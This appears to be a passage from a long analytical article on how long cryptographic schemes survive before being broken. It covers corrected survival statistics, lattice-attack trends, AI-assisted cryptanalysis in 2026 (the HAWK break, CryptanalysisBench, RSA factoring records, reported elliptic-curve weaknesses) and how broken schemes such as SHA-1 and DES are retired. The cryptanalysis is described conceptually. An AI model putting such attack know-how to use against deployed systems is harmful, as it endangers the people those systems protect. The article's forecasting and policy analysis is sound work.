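- **Matsumoto–Imai/HFE (1988).** This entry joins two schemes. The starting date belongs to Matsumoto–Imai, which Jacques Patarin broke in 1995, at age seven. The final date, 2003, belongs to an attack on HFE, which Patarin proposed in 1996 as a repair.
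- **NTRUSign (2003).** The listed age of 13 would mean a break in 2016, but the source that Gupta and Rana cite is from 2012. In that source, Ducas and Nguyen, in *Learning a Zonotope and More*, broke a strengthened version. Nguyen and Regev (2006), in *Learning a Parallelepiped*, had already broken the basic one, at age three.
- **GGH (1997).** Its designers proposed both an encryption scheme and a signature scheme. Nguyen found a serious flaw in the encryption in 1999, at age two, and he and Regev broke the signatures in 2006, at age nine. Gupta and Rana file GGH under signatures, so their age of nine is defensible.

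With the earliest date for all five, the calculation becomes:

| Age at break | Scheme | *n* | *d* | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GGH | 22 | 1 | 0.955 |
| 3 | NTRUSign | 21 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 4 | Merkle–Hellman | 20 | 1 | 0.864 |
| 6 | SFLASH, MD4 | 19 | 2 | 0.773 |
| 7 | Matsumoto–Imai | 17 | 1 | 0.727 |
| 11 | SIDH | 14 | 1 | 0.675 |
| 12 | MD5 | 12 | 1 | 0.619 |
| 17 | Rainbow | 9 | 1 | 0.550 |
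| 22 | SHA-1 | 7 | 1 | 0.472 |

Ten-year survival falls from 0.86 to 0.73. It is 0.72 if GGH stays at nine years, and still 0.72 if the 2012 date is also used for NTRUSign, because all of these breaks happen within the first ten years. The median stays at 22 years because the corrections move breaks to earlier ages without adding any.

The corrections also change the shape of the curve, which may matter more to a forecaster than the median does. With the corrected dates, 27% of schemes fail in their first ten years, and 24% of those that remain fail in the next ten. On this evidence, a ten-year-old scheme is about as likely to fail in the coming decade as a new one. With the published dates, the figures are 14% and 40%, because early breaks were recorded late, which made it look as if new schemes had a safe period.

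The list also omits shared-key ciphers, but this matters little. Adding DES and RC4 as broken after 21 years (for RC4, from the 1994 leak to the practical attack on TLS) and AES as unbroken after 27 gives a median of 21 years with either set of dates.

### Drift and jumps

A single survival curve mixes two processes. In drift, attackers find cheaper ways to run known attacks. In a jump, somebody finds a new attack. DES was broken by drift and SIKE by a jump. Gupta and Rana attribute every failure they list to jumps, but SHA-1's 22 years are better described as ten years before a jump in 2005, followed by twelve years of drift until someone could afford the computation. This is why the choice of date for SHA-1 makes such a difference.

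Drift can be measured repeatedly over time, and Gupta and Rana use measurements from attacks on lattices. The security of ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on keys that NIST standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers, depends on how hard it is to find very short vectors in a lattice. The best general attacks use sieving, which starts with a huge list of long vectors and repeatedly subtracts one from another to get shorter ones. The work grows as 2^(*cβ*), where *β* is the size of the lattice blocks the attacker must handle and *c* is a constant that better algorithms reduce. For ML-KEM-768, the middle of three versions, *β* is about 637.

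Between 2008 and 2016, researchers lowered *c* from 0.415 to 0.292. At this block size, that is an improvement of 637 × 0.123, or 78.35 bits, which is 9.79 bits a year. *c* then stayed at 0.292 for nine years. Anyone who extended the earlier trend from 2016 would have expected the cost of the attack to drop from 2^186 to below 2^128 by 2022. Gupta and Rana rightly decline to extrapolate the yearly figure and instead model how often improvements arrive.

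The model treats improvements as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. If λ were known, the chance of no improvement in five years would be e^(−5λ). Since λ is not known, the model gives it a probability distribution, here a gamma distribution with two parameters that act like a count of events and a number of years. Gupta and Rana start with four events in eight years. Nine years without an event leave the count at four and raise the years to 17, so the average estimate of the rate falls from 0.5 a year to 4/17, or 0.235. Averaging e^(−5λ) over the updated distribution gives a simple result:

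P(no improvement in five years) = (17 / (17 + 5))^4 = (17/22)^4 = 0.357

Before the nine years without an improvement, the same formula gave a probability of (8/13)^4, or 0.14, that five years would pass without one. Another five such years are now much more likely, but the model still gives a 64% chance of at least one improvement in that time. Gupta and Rana estimate that an average improvement would reduce the work needed for the attack by 26.12 bits. Multiplying this by 0.643 gives an expected loss of 16.8 bits over five years from the next improvement alone.

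These results depend on the starting assumptions. The average step of 26.12 bits comes from dividing the total of 78.35 by three, but the model starts with four events. Starting with three would raise the chance of five quiet years to 0.46. Gupta and Rana also tried a grid of other starting values, for which the formula gives values from 0.14 to 0.69.

It is also debatable how quiet the years after 2016 were. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Gaussian Difference Dynamics*, still list 0.2925 as the best exponent for practical sieving on an ordinary computer, which adds a tenth quiet year and raises the probability slightly, to 0.375. But the exponent for quantum computers improved to 0.2563 in 2023, according to *An Improved Quantum Algorithm for 3-Tuple Lattice Sieving* (2025). Gupta and Rana use an older value of 0.2653, a difference of nearly six bits at their block size. Attackers can also save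 work without changing the exponent. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counts advances in lattice attacks in every year from 2018 to 2023, including one that took almost ten bits off an estimate for the smallest version of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM.

The assumption of a constant rate also looks doubtful. Gao and colleagues study algorithms whose running time can be proved, whereas the practical attacks rely on plausible but unproved assumptions. The best provable exponent for arbitrary lattices stayed at 1 from 2015 until 2026, when researchers lowered it five times in one year, to 0.413. These algorithms don't make ML-KEM easier to attack, because the practical attacks already have a lower exponent. But they show how several improvements can come quickly after years without any, as researchers build on each other's ideas (and, in the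 case of Gao and colleagues, get help from the AI system Codex). A model that treats improvements as independent will underestimate such bursts.

Jumps are harder to forecast because there is no gradual decline in the effort an attack takes. Gupta and Rana ran a small retrospective test of which later breaks could have been anticipated from those before 2015. Earlier failures in the same family pointed to NTRUSign, SHA-1 and Rainbow, while only the structure of SIDH gave any warning of its collapse. The test is weaker than it looks, because NTRUSign counts as a later break only if its age is mistakenly taken as 13, and excluding it leaves three cases.

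### Which schemes get into the record

Famous schemes dominate Gupta and Rana's list, and a scheme usually has to survive for some years to become famous. Bernstein avoided this bias toward long-lived schemes by taking all 69 designs that NIST posted in 2017 at the start of its competition for quantum-resistant schemes. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that researchers had attacked eight of them by the end of 2017, some within days. Researchers had broken 21 by the end of the first round, in January 2019, and 33, or 48%, by November 2023. Only two of those 33, Rainbow and SIKE, are in Gupta and Rana's list, where SIKE appears under the name of its parent, SIDH.

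Bernstein counts a design as broken if a published attack on its smallest version is easier than finding a 128-bit AES key, so his total of 33 includes theoretical breaks. Researchers demonstrated attacks on 20 of them. Even if only those 20 count, 71% of the designs survived about six years, compared with 91% on Gupta and Rana's published curve and 77% on the corrected one. Bernstein also cites an older estimate, based on the 15 candidates in the competition that produced AES, that a design has about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within a year. The first round of the later competition lasted just over a year and had a similar rate, with 21 of 69 designs broken.

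Schemes can fail even after experts select them. NIST took 28 of the original designs into the second round, and researchers had broken ten of them by November 2023, four with demonstrated attacks. Of the 20 designs that NIST rejected while they were still unbroken, researchers have broken only two. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choices attracted more attackers.

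If the second explanation is right, a survival curve's treatment of unbroken schemes is less reliable, since some may have survived because hardly anyone has tried to break them. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of schemes for testing whether language models can do cryptanalysis, includes designs that left competitions early and have no known break, and its description says that practical attacks on them may exist. Neglect can also prolong the life of a scheme that eventually breaks. Nguyen and Regev recall that GGH signatures attracted little research until 2003, when a company proposed NTRUSign, which used the same design. GGH was broken three years later, so most of its nine-year lifetime reflects a lack of interest. A scheme's age is a poor substitute for the amount of expert effort it has withstood, but nobody records that effort.

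Breaks also come in clusters. Wang's team announced collisions in MD4 and MD5 in the same paper and attacked SHA-1 the following year. Nguyen and Regev recovered an NTRUSign key from about 400 signatures, and Ducas and Nguyen broke the designers' repaired version with a modified form of the same method and 8,000 signatures. If the three hash functions count as one discovery and the two lattice schemes as another, Gupta and Rana's ten breaks become seven. Counted the same way, the ten failures among NIST's second-round choices become six, because one paper broke four related designs and another broke two. Gupta and Rana allow for a shared risk within each group of related schemes, but their interval of 0.26 to 0.77 matches the formula for independent cases and is probably too narrow.

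The unbroken schemes could also fail in clusters. A large quantum computer would defeat three of the six cases that have lasted longer than 22 years, namely RSA and two forms of the discrete-logarithm problem.

The record omits secret breaks, so the recorded lifetimes are upper limits. Late dates, neglect and the preference for famous schemes also make the record too optimistic. Another bias may make it too pessimistic. Gupta and Rana describe their list as a chronology of breaks, and someone compiling such a list will remember dramatic failures more easily than schemes that held up. Three of their five hash functions are broken, compared with nine of the 21 in Electric Coin Company's broader survey. For a well-known scheme that has already withstood years of attack, a median of about two decades is a reasonable starting point. For a new design, the NIST pool is a better guide, and it implies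 roughly a one-in-three chance of a published break in the first year.

### Flaws in the software

A sound scheme can still fail because of a mistake in the code that implements it. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, studied reported vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, which other software relies on for encryption. For three of the libraries, they could work out when each flaw was first released and when a fixed version came out. The median gap, over 201 flaws, was 4.18 years. The median ranged from 1.65 years in GnuTLS to 12.43 years in Mozilla's library, for which they had to estimate the affected versions by hand.

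This figure measures how long a flaw went uncorrected, so it can't be compared with the 22 years for designs, which comes from a survival curve of how long schemes went unbroken. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, the same mistake as averaging only the broken schemes, and many users install corrections late. Blessing and colleagues therefore call it a lower bound.

The number of flaws is a better guide to how often software fails than to how long a scheme lasts. OpenSSL, the most widely used of the libraries, had 153 reported vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2020, about one every 26 days. Across the libraries, only 27% of the flaws were cryptographic, while 37% were memory-handling errors, which can occur in any program written in the same languages. Developers can usually fix such a flaw in an update and keep the scheme, whereas a break in the design forces everyone to move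 to a different scheme. An organisation that relies on cryptography has to be ready to update its software every few weeks and to replace a scheme perhaps once in a generation.

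## Cryptanalysis done by AI systems

Human researchers found the breaks behind these lifetimes, so the median of about two decades reflects how quickly people break schemes. In 2026 AI systems also found new attacks, which could raise the failure rate. With the corrected dates, a ten-year-old scheme has a 76% chance of lasting another ten years. If breaks arrived twice as often at every age, that chance would be 0.76^2, or 58%. At five times the rate, it would be 0.76^5, or 25%. Nobody has measured how much AI raises the rate, but the attacks published so far suggest that the increase differs greatly between kinds of scheme.

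### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It entered a competition for additional signature schemes that NIST announced in 2022 and survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On 28 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed with one researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees.

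A HAWK public key describes a rotated lattice, and the private key amounts to the rotation that turns it back into a standard grid. Finding that rotation from the public key alone is called the Lattice Isomorphism Problem. The attack exploits a symmetry called an automorphism, a movement of the lattice that puts every point exactly where another point was, much as a quarter turn leaves a sheet of squared paper looking the same. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find an automorphism beyond the obvious ones would enable an attack, but they did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one, which leaves an attacker far fewer possibilities to search.

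For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size to regain their original security. That would remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the day after the attack came out. They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them.

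The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Finding the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. Renting graphics cards for the first SHA-1 collision would have cost at least $110,000, but that would only have paid for running an attack that researchers had been improving for more than a decade. Jumps used to depend on one of a few experts having the right idea, but now a company can pay for a search. The HAWK figure covers only one success, however. Anthropic described its strongest attacks without counting the searches that failed, so the average cost of a break is unknown.

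### Weakened versions of AES and other ciphers

The same announcement included an attack on a reduced version of AES. The full cipher with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on seven rounds.

Attacks of this type, called meet-in-the-middle attacks, store a huge table of partial calculations and look for matches in it. In one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look each one up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but it and some other improvements make the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time.

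Full AES is unaffected. Even the seven-round attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under one key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The full cipher has three more rounds, and each round adds a great deal of work for the attacker. *CryptanalysisBench* puts the best known attacks at about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Going from six rounds to seven therefore multiplies the work by about 2^60, while an 800-fold gain is a factor of less than 2^10.

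Mythos Preview made larger gains on ciphers that have attracted less attention than AES. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, took 2^86 operations. The model's attack recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a losing finalist in the AES competition. Its improvements on SHA-1 and two other well-known designs were less than tenfold.

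### A test on 191 schemes

Anthropic chose which successes to publish, but *CryptanalysisBench* (July 2026) tests models on a fixed list of targets. Researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions took 183 of its 191 schemes from four NIST competitions. They found published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes and none on the other 142.

In each task the model receives the scheme's source code and writes a program to attack the scheme, for example by recovering a key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The benchmark then reruns the attack with fresh secrets, and the model gets no credit for a plausible argument if the attack fails.

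The five models tested broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, or 65% to 86%. Claude Mythos 5 broke the most and GLM-5.2 the fewest. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so no company can withdraw that level of ability. When a model failed, it had usually identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before producing working code.

These scores may partly reflect memory, because the models could have read about the attacks during training. The researchers checked the transcripts of successful runs to see whether the models had recalled a published attack or rediscovered it. In many cases the models had used a different weakness or a variant of the known attack, which suggests real ability. The 142 schemes without a published practical attack give better evidence, because the models had much less to remember.

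Each model broke between six and twelve of those schemes at full strength. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a cipher that also detects tampering, using the same two queries. Mythos 5 also attacked KINDI, a public-key scheme, by sending it messages and watching how decryption responded. The result exposed an error in the published proof that KINDI could withstand such attacks. Other successful attacks, such as those against LIMA and DAGS, exploited gaps in the specification that left the software weak.

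A survival table compiled a year earlier would have counted most of these designs as unbroken. The correction is small, at 4% to 8% of the 142, but the researchers used off-the-shelf agents and modest budgets. The breaks also support the suspicion that some schemes in the record survived because few people had tried to break them. The models also broke 24 to 61 scaled-down variants, but that figure is less reliable because the researchers used an AI model to weaken many of the schemes, and it sometimes introduced flaws by accident.

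### Faster factoring of RSA numbers

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored an 862-bit challenge number on 3 September with the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one on 19 September with Claude. In both cases the agents adapted existing open-source software for graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

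This is drift, since the method was already known. The best factoring method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, and the standard estimate of its running time for a number *N* is

e^(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, which leaves out smaller terms, 896 bits takes about seven times as much work as 829. Six years of cheaper computing could have offset much of that increase, so the agents probably contributed mainly the engineering labour that nobody else had supplied. A 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and Weis said many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break keys of that size. A 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one.

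### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the companies or the systems. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Sabin and Olson (2026) reported in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that eight technology companies joined the call to upgrade.

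Otto connected the warning with papers on lattices that Anthropic had released two days earlier. The papers describe a quantum algorithm that exploits the algebraic structure of the lattices behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as each structured component gets larger. But the standards raise security by adding components of a fixed size. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks.

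The warning concerned weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same scheme would not remove them. The companies said the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no scheme and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

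Neither the NSA's announcement nor the companies' statement mentions RSA. Rumours that somebody had broken it were spreading on social media before the warning, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, called them false. The blogger Andy Wang (2026), citing the *Financial Times* in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says the undisclosed discovery does not affect RSA. RSA still counts as unbroken at the key sizes now in normal use.

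The status of elliptic-curve cryptography is less clear. In these schemes, the private key is the number of times a public point must be added to itself to reach another public point, and finding that number is supposed to be infeasible. Web browsers, messaging services and cryptocurrency wallets rely on it. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic curves. According to the newspaper's sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the discovery in November. The joint statement describes the two discoveries as separate.

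Google's response fits this report. According to its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser will stop trusting certification authorities whose keys use P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Google refers to "increased urgency" but doesn't describe an attack. It prefers replacement authorities that comply with CNSA 1.0, an older NSA list of approved schemes. The NSA advisory that Andy Wang quotes also points to that list for systems that cannot yet switch to quantum-resistant schemes.

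CNSA 1.0 includes a larger elliptic curve, P-384. Recommending that curve would make little sense if the new attack worked at every key size, as the one on SIKE did. The attack therefore probably makes 256-bit curves easy enough to break to be a concern, while leaving larger ones some safety margin. This is an inference from official advice, and nobody has published the attack or how much computation it needs.

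Elliptic curves therefore also count as unbroken on the public record. But a forecaster should treat them as censored in October 2026, counting them as unbroken only up to that date. Even this is slightly biased, because the reason for censoring them is a reported weakness. A confirmed break would come about 40 years after cryptographers first proposed the method, too late to change a median of 22 years, but it would show that a method can fail after four decades of use and study.

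### The time it takes to check an attack

Mythos Preview found the improved AES attack in a week. Two researchers then spent nearly a month and several hundred hours checking it before they were confident in it, partly because they first had to learn the cryptography. The HAWK and LEA attacks were much easier to verify because, unlike with the seven-round AES attack, a researcher can run the program on a random key and see whether it recovers the key.

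Even before AI, theoretical breaks such as the 2^63 attack on SHA-1 had to wait for reviewers. Models already report software flaws faster than people can process them, and Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck in cryptography too as models produce more results. So practical breaks will probably enter the record promptly, while theoretical ones will arrive late and sometimes turn out to be wrong. AI can speed up some of the checking. CIRG assessed Anthropic's lattice results two weeks after several of its members received them, and used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needs.

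### Shorter lifetimes or stronger schemes

The evidence supports two opposite forecasts. In the pessimistic one, AI shortens every stage of a scheme's life. It finds ideas that reveal the first weakness sooner, as with HAWK, and supplies engineering that makes a practical break possible sooner, as with the RSA records. Defenders do not speed up to match, because replacing a standard in hardware and software can take years.

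The optimistic forecast begins with the fact that HAWK was never in use. NIST holds open competitions so that researchers can find flaws like HAWK's before deployment, and Anthropic argues that AI will strengthen this review and make the surviving schemes more secure. Anthropic sells the models that would do the reviewing, but its argument can be judged without trusting the company. The timing also supports the forecast, since much of the world is only now choosing replacements for its public-key schemes.

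One forecast measures a design's lifetime from publication, and the other measures it from deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 new designs have a fatal flaw. If human reviewers catch 15, the 85 designs that go into use include 15 bad ones, or 18%. If AI review catches 24, only six of the remaining 76 are bad, or 8%. More designs then fail soon after publication, so lifetimes measured from publication get shorter. Lifetimes measured from deployment may get longer, although attackers with AI would find the last six flaws sooner. Schemes already in use don't benefit, because they were reviewed before these models existed, and any fatal flaw the models find in them now shortens their lifetimes.

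How much AI raises the failure rate also seems to depend on the type of scheme. Public-key schemes need mathematical structure, and AI found its most serious results there, in HAWK's symmetry and reportedly in elliptic curves. For full-strength AES and SHA-2, nothing published in 2026 justifies a large increase in the failure rate. A forecaster might reasonably keep the old rate for well-studied ciphers and hash functions and test several higher rates for public-key schemes.

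Better estimates would require a record of failed attacks. Human effort has always been hard to measure, but a laboratory can log the hours and money it spends running models against each scheme. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes that runs on ordinary computers. This result is useful for such a record, and would be more useful if Anthropic also published the effort spent. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much work each attempt took. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays reports by Axios and Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused this research at the US government's request. The pause also deprives new designs of the review on which the optimistic forecast depends, while laboratories elsewhere remain free to look for attacks.

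## How cryptography retires a broken scheme

If AI systems find breaks sooner, users will have less time to replace a scheme before it fails. Replacement has always been slow. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the draft of NIST's plan for resisting quantum computers, estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to go from standard to full use. Removing an old one can take longer, as SHA-1 shows.

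### SHA-1's withdrawal

Wang's team announced its theoretical attack on SHA-1 in February 2005. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures and time stamps "as soon as practical", and to use only SHA-2 for them after 2010. Agencies could keep SHA-1 for uses that collisions do not threaten, such as deriving keys and generating random numbers.

The 2010 deadline slipped by three years. NIST deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011 and disallowed it for most of them at the end of 2013. Agencies could still verify old SHA-1 signatures.

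The major web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in early 2017. Google (2016) scheduled the change in Chrome for the end of January. Firefox introduced it gradually, and according to Mozilla's *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017), it was due to reach the last users on 24 February, the day after researchers announced the first collision. Dark Reading's *NIST Finally Retires SHA-1, Kind Of* (2022) reports that Microsoft removed SHA-1 from Windows Update in 2020.

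The remaining federal uses of SHA-1 are due to end on 31 December 2030. When NIST announced that date in December 2022, 2,272 cryptographic modules it had validated in the previous five years still supported SHA-1, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). A module is the software or hardware that does the encrypting or signing in a larger product. NIST had validated all of these modules after the first collision.

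The figure overstates the danger, because a module can support SHA-1 and use it only where collisions do no harm. Goldman (2026) asked in *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1* whether SHA-1 was still approved, and another developer replied that it was, for uses that need only preimage resistance.

The full withdrawal of SHA-1 will have taken almost 26 years from the theoretical break and almost 14 from the practical one. For web certificates, the lag was 12 years from the theoretical break and zero from the practical one. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for most new federal signatures almost nine years after the theoretical break and three years before the practical one. The uses that collisions threatened most ended first, so a single figure for the time to retire SHA-1 would omit these differences.

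### DES, MD5 and RC4

| Scheme and use | Practical break | End of use | Years from break to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, federal standard | 1998 | 2005 | 7 |
| Triple DES, new federal encryption | 2016 | End of 2023 | 7 |
| MD5, new public web certificates | 2004 | End of 2008 | 4 |
| MD5, certificates that Firefox accepts | 2004 | 2012 | 8 |
| RC4, web traffic in Chrome | 2015 | 2016 | Less than 1 |
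| SHA-1, most new federal signatures | 2017 | End of 2013 | −3 |
| SHA-1, public web certificates | 2017 | 2017 | 0 |
| SHA-1, all new federal protection | 2017 | End of 2030 (planned) | 14 |

NIST restricted DES to existing systems in 1999, the year after the EFF's machine found a key, and withdrew the standard in 2005. Many users moved to triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three keys. This fixed the short key but kept the short 64-bit blocks, which researchers exploited in 2016 to recover a login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of traffic encrypted under one key. NIST disallowed triple DES for new encryption after 2023, so a cipher built from DES protected some federal data for 25 years after the EFF's demonstration. Diffie's prediction that people would keep using DES for decades was about right.

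Public certificate authorities quickly stopped issuing MD5 certificates in December 2008, but any certificate already forged would keep working until browsers refused it. Firefox began refusing such certificates in October 2012. Microsoft's licensing service also went on issuing certificates with MD5 after the public authorities had stopped.

RC4 left web traffic much faster. In February 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS protocol, published RFC 7465. This rule forbids browsers from offering RC4 and servers from choosing it, even if the connection then fails. Vanhoef and Piessens published their practical attack five months later. Google dropped RC4 in Chrome 48, released in January 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Chrome To Block Sites With New SHA-1 Certificates Next Year* reported similar timelines for Firefox and Edge.

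RC4 was easy to remove because browsers and servers choose a cipher each time they connect, and most already supported AES. Nobody had to reissue a certificate or convert stored data.

### Why removal takes so long

No single organisation controls all the parts that must change. As Moody and colleagues explain, a standards body first has to revise the protocols that will use the new algorithm. Programmers then add it to software libraries, manufacturers add it to security chips, and certificate authorities start issuing certificates that use it. Developers of ordinary applications can switch only after these steps. Anyone involved can delay the rest, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

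A device that installs only signed software needs built-in code to check the signatures, and manufacturers sometimes make that code impossible to update, so the signature scheme must last as long as the device. Payment terminals caused a similar problem for SHA-1. SecurityWeek reported that in February 2016, after certificate authorities had agreed to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, Mozilla let Symantec issue nine more to the payment processor Worldpay. Worldpay still had card terminals that could not handle SHA-2.

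Compatibility problems can also appear without warning. Some companies and schools run appliances that decrypt their users' web traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again with their own certificate. If that certificate uses SHA-1, a browser that rejects SHA-1 cannot open any secure site. Mozilla ran into this problem in January 2016, when it first tried to block new SHA-1 certificates, and did not know how common such appliances were. Before trying again, it ran an experiment in which an add-on connected to a Mozilla site and checked whether it received the expected certificate.

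Stored data keeps a broken scheme in use even when all the software can be updated. People will still have to check old signatures after 2030, so NIST will leave the SHA-1 specification available. In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a discussion about NSS, the cryptographic library in Firefox, the developer msirringhaus wanted to start work well before 2031 because some databases hold SHA-1 hashes of passwords. Software that dropped SHA-1 could no longer check those passwords. Another developer noted that Mozilla had still been signing browser extensions with SHA-1 years after removing it from web certificates.

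Government purchasing adds further delay. Vendors must have their modules validated every five years, so a module that passed in December 2022 could stay on the market until December 2027 without another review. NIST gave vendors eight years' notice that SHA-1 would be retired, but warned them not to wait because applications pile up before a deadline. After 2030 the federal government may not buy modules that still use SHA-1.

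### Deadlines set by browser makers

The web moved away from SHA-1 faster than the government did because a few companies could impose a deadline on everyone else. Microsoft announced in 2013 that its software would stop trusting SHA-1 certificates in 2017. Google and Mozilla had adopted the same timetable by September 2014, according to DigiCert's *Mozilla to Add SHA-1 Security Warnings* (2014).

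Under the plan, certificate authorities would stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, and browsers would stop trusting the remaining ones a year later. The gap gave existing certificates time to expire. Visitors to a site that missed the second date would see a security warning, which gave the site's owner a strong commercial reason to comply. By November 2016 only 2.5% of the certificates in use on the web relied on SHA-1, according to *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*, a guide from AffirmTrust, which sells certificates.

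After Karpman's group found a collision in SHA-1's compression function in October 2015, the browser makers considered bringing the final date forward six months, to July 2016, as CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff* reported. They kept the early 2017 date, according to The Register's *Microsoft plans St Valentine's Day massacre for SHA‑1* (2016), and it turned out to be just soon enough.

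Private networks could ignore the browser makers' deadline, because Firefox continued to accept SHA-1 certificates from authorities that a company had added to its own computers by hand. The same method can work much faster when the danger seems closer. Google plans to stop trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys in March 2027, about three months after the NSA's warning, whereas Microsoft gave users of SHA-1 more than three years.

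### Replacing public-key schemes before the break

The move to quantum-resistant cryptography is the largest attempt so far to replace schemes before anyone can break them. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at the key sizes people use, but it would need a larger quantum computer than anyone has built. AES and SHA-2 are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks, and NIST does not expect to replace them.

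NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024 and the final version of its timetable, IR 8547, on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA, elliptic curves and related public-key schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the smallest key sizes in 2030, but Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) notes that the final version covers every approved size. The wider coverage makes sense because a somewhat longer key offers little protection against Shor's algorithm.

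The most sensitive federal systems have less time. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, requires them to use quantum-resistant methods to establish keys by 31 December 2030 and to sign data by 31 December 2031. The order covers "high value assets" and "high impact systems", but not national security systems, which have their own rules. It also calls for a rule that would hold certain federal contractors to NIST's standards by the end of 2030 and directs NIST to speed up its validation of modules.

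These dates are ambitious by past standards. If adoption takes 10 to 20 years from August 2024, it will finish between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the 2035 deadline would require close to the fastest pace that Moody and colleagues thought likely. The 2030 deadline allows little more than six years. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin".

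Preparation has been slow. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that none of 24 agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined. Many problems were basic, such as incomplete lists of the systems that use vulnerable cryptography. To address the lack of anyone in charge, the executive order requires each agency to name one person to lead its migration. Some companies are moving faster. Coker reports that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish in 2029.

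### Harvest now, decrypt later

Key establishment has the earlier deadline because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today, store them and read them once a quantum computer exists. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". An organisation that changes its encryption in 2030 cannot protect messages that attackers have already copied.

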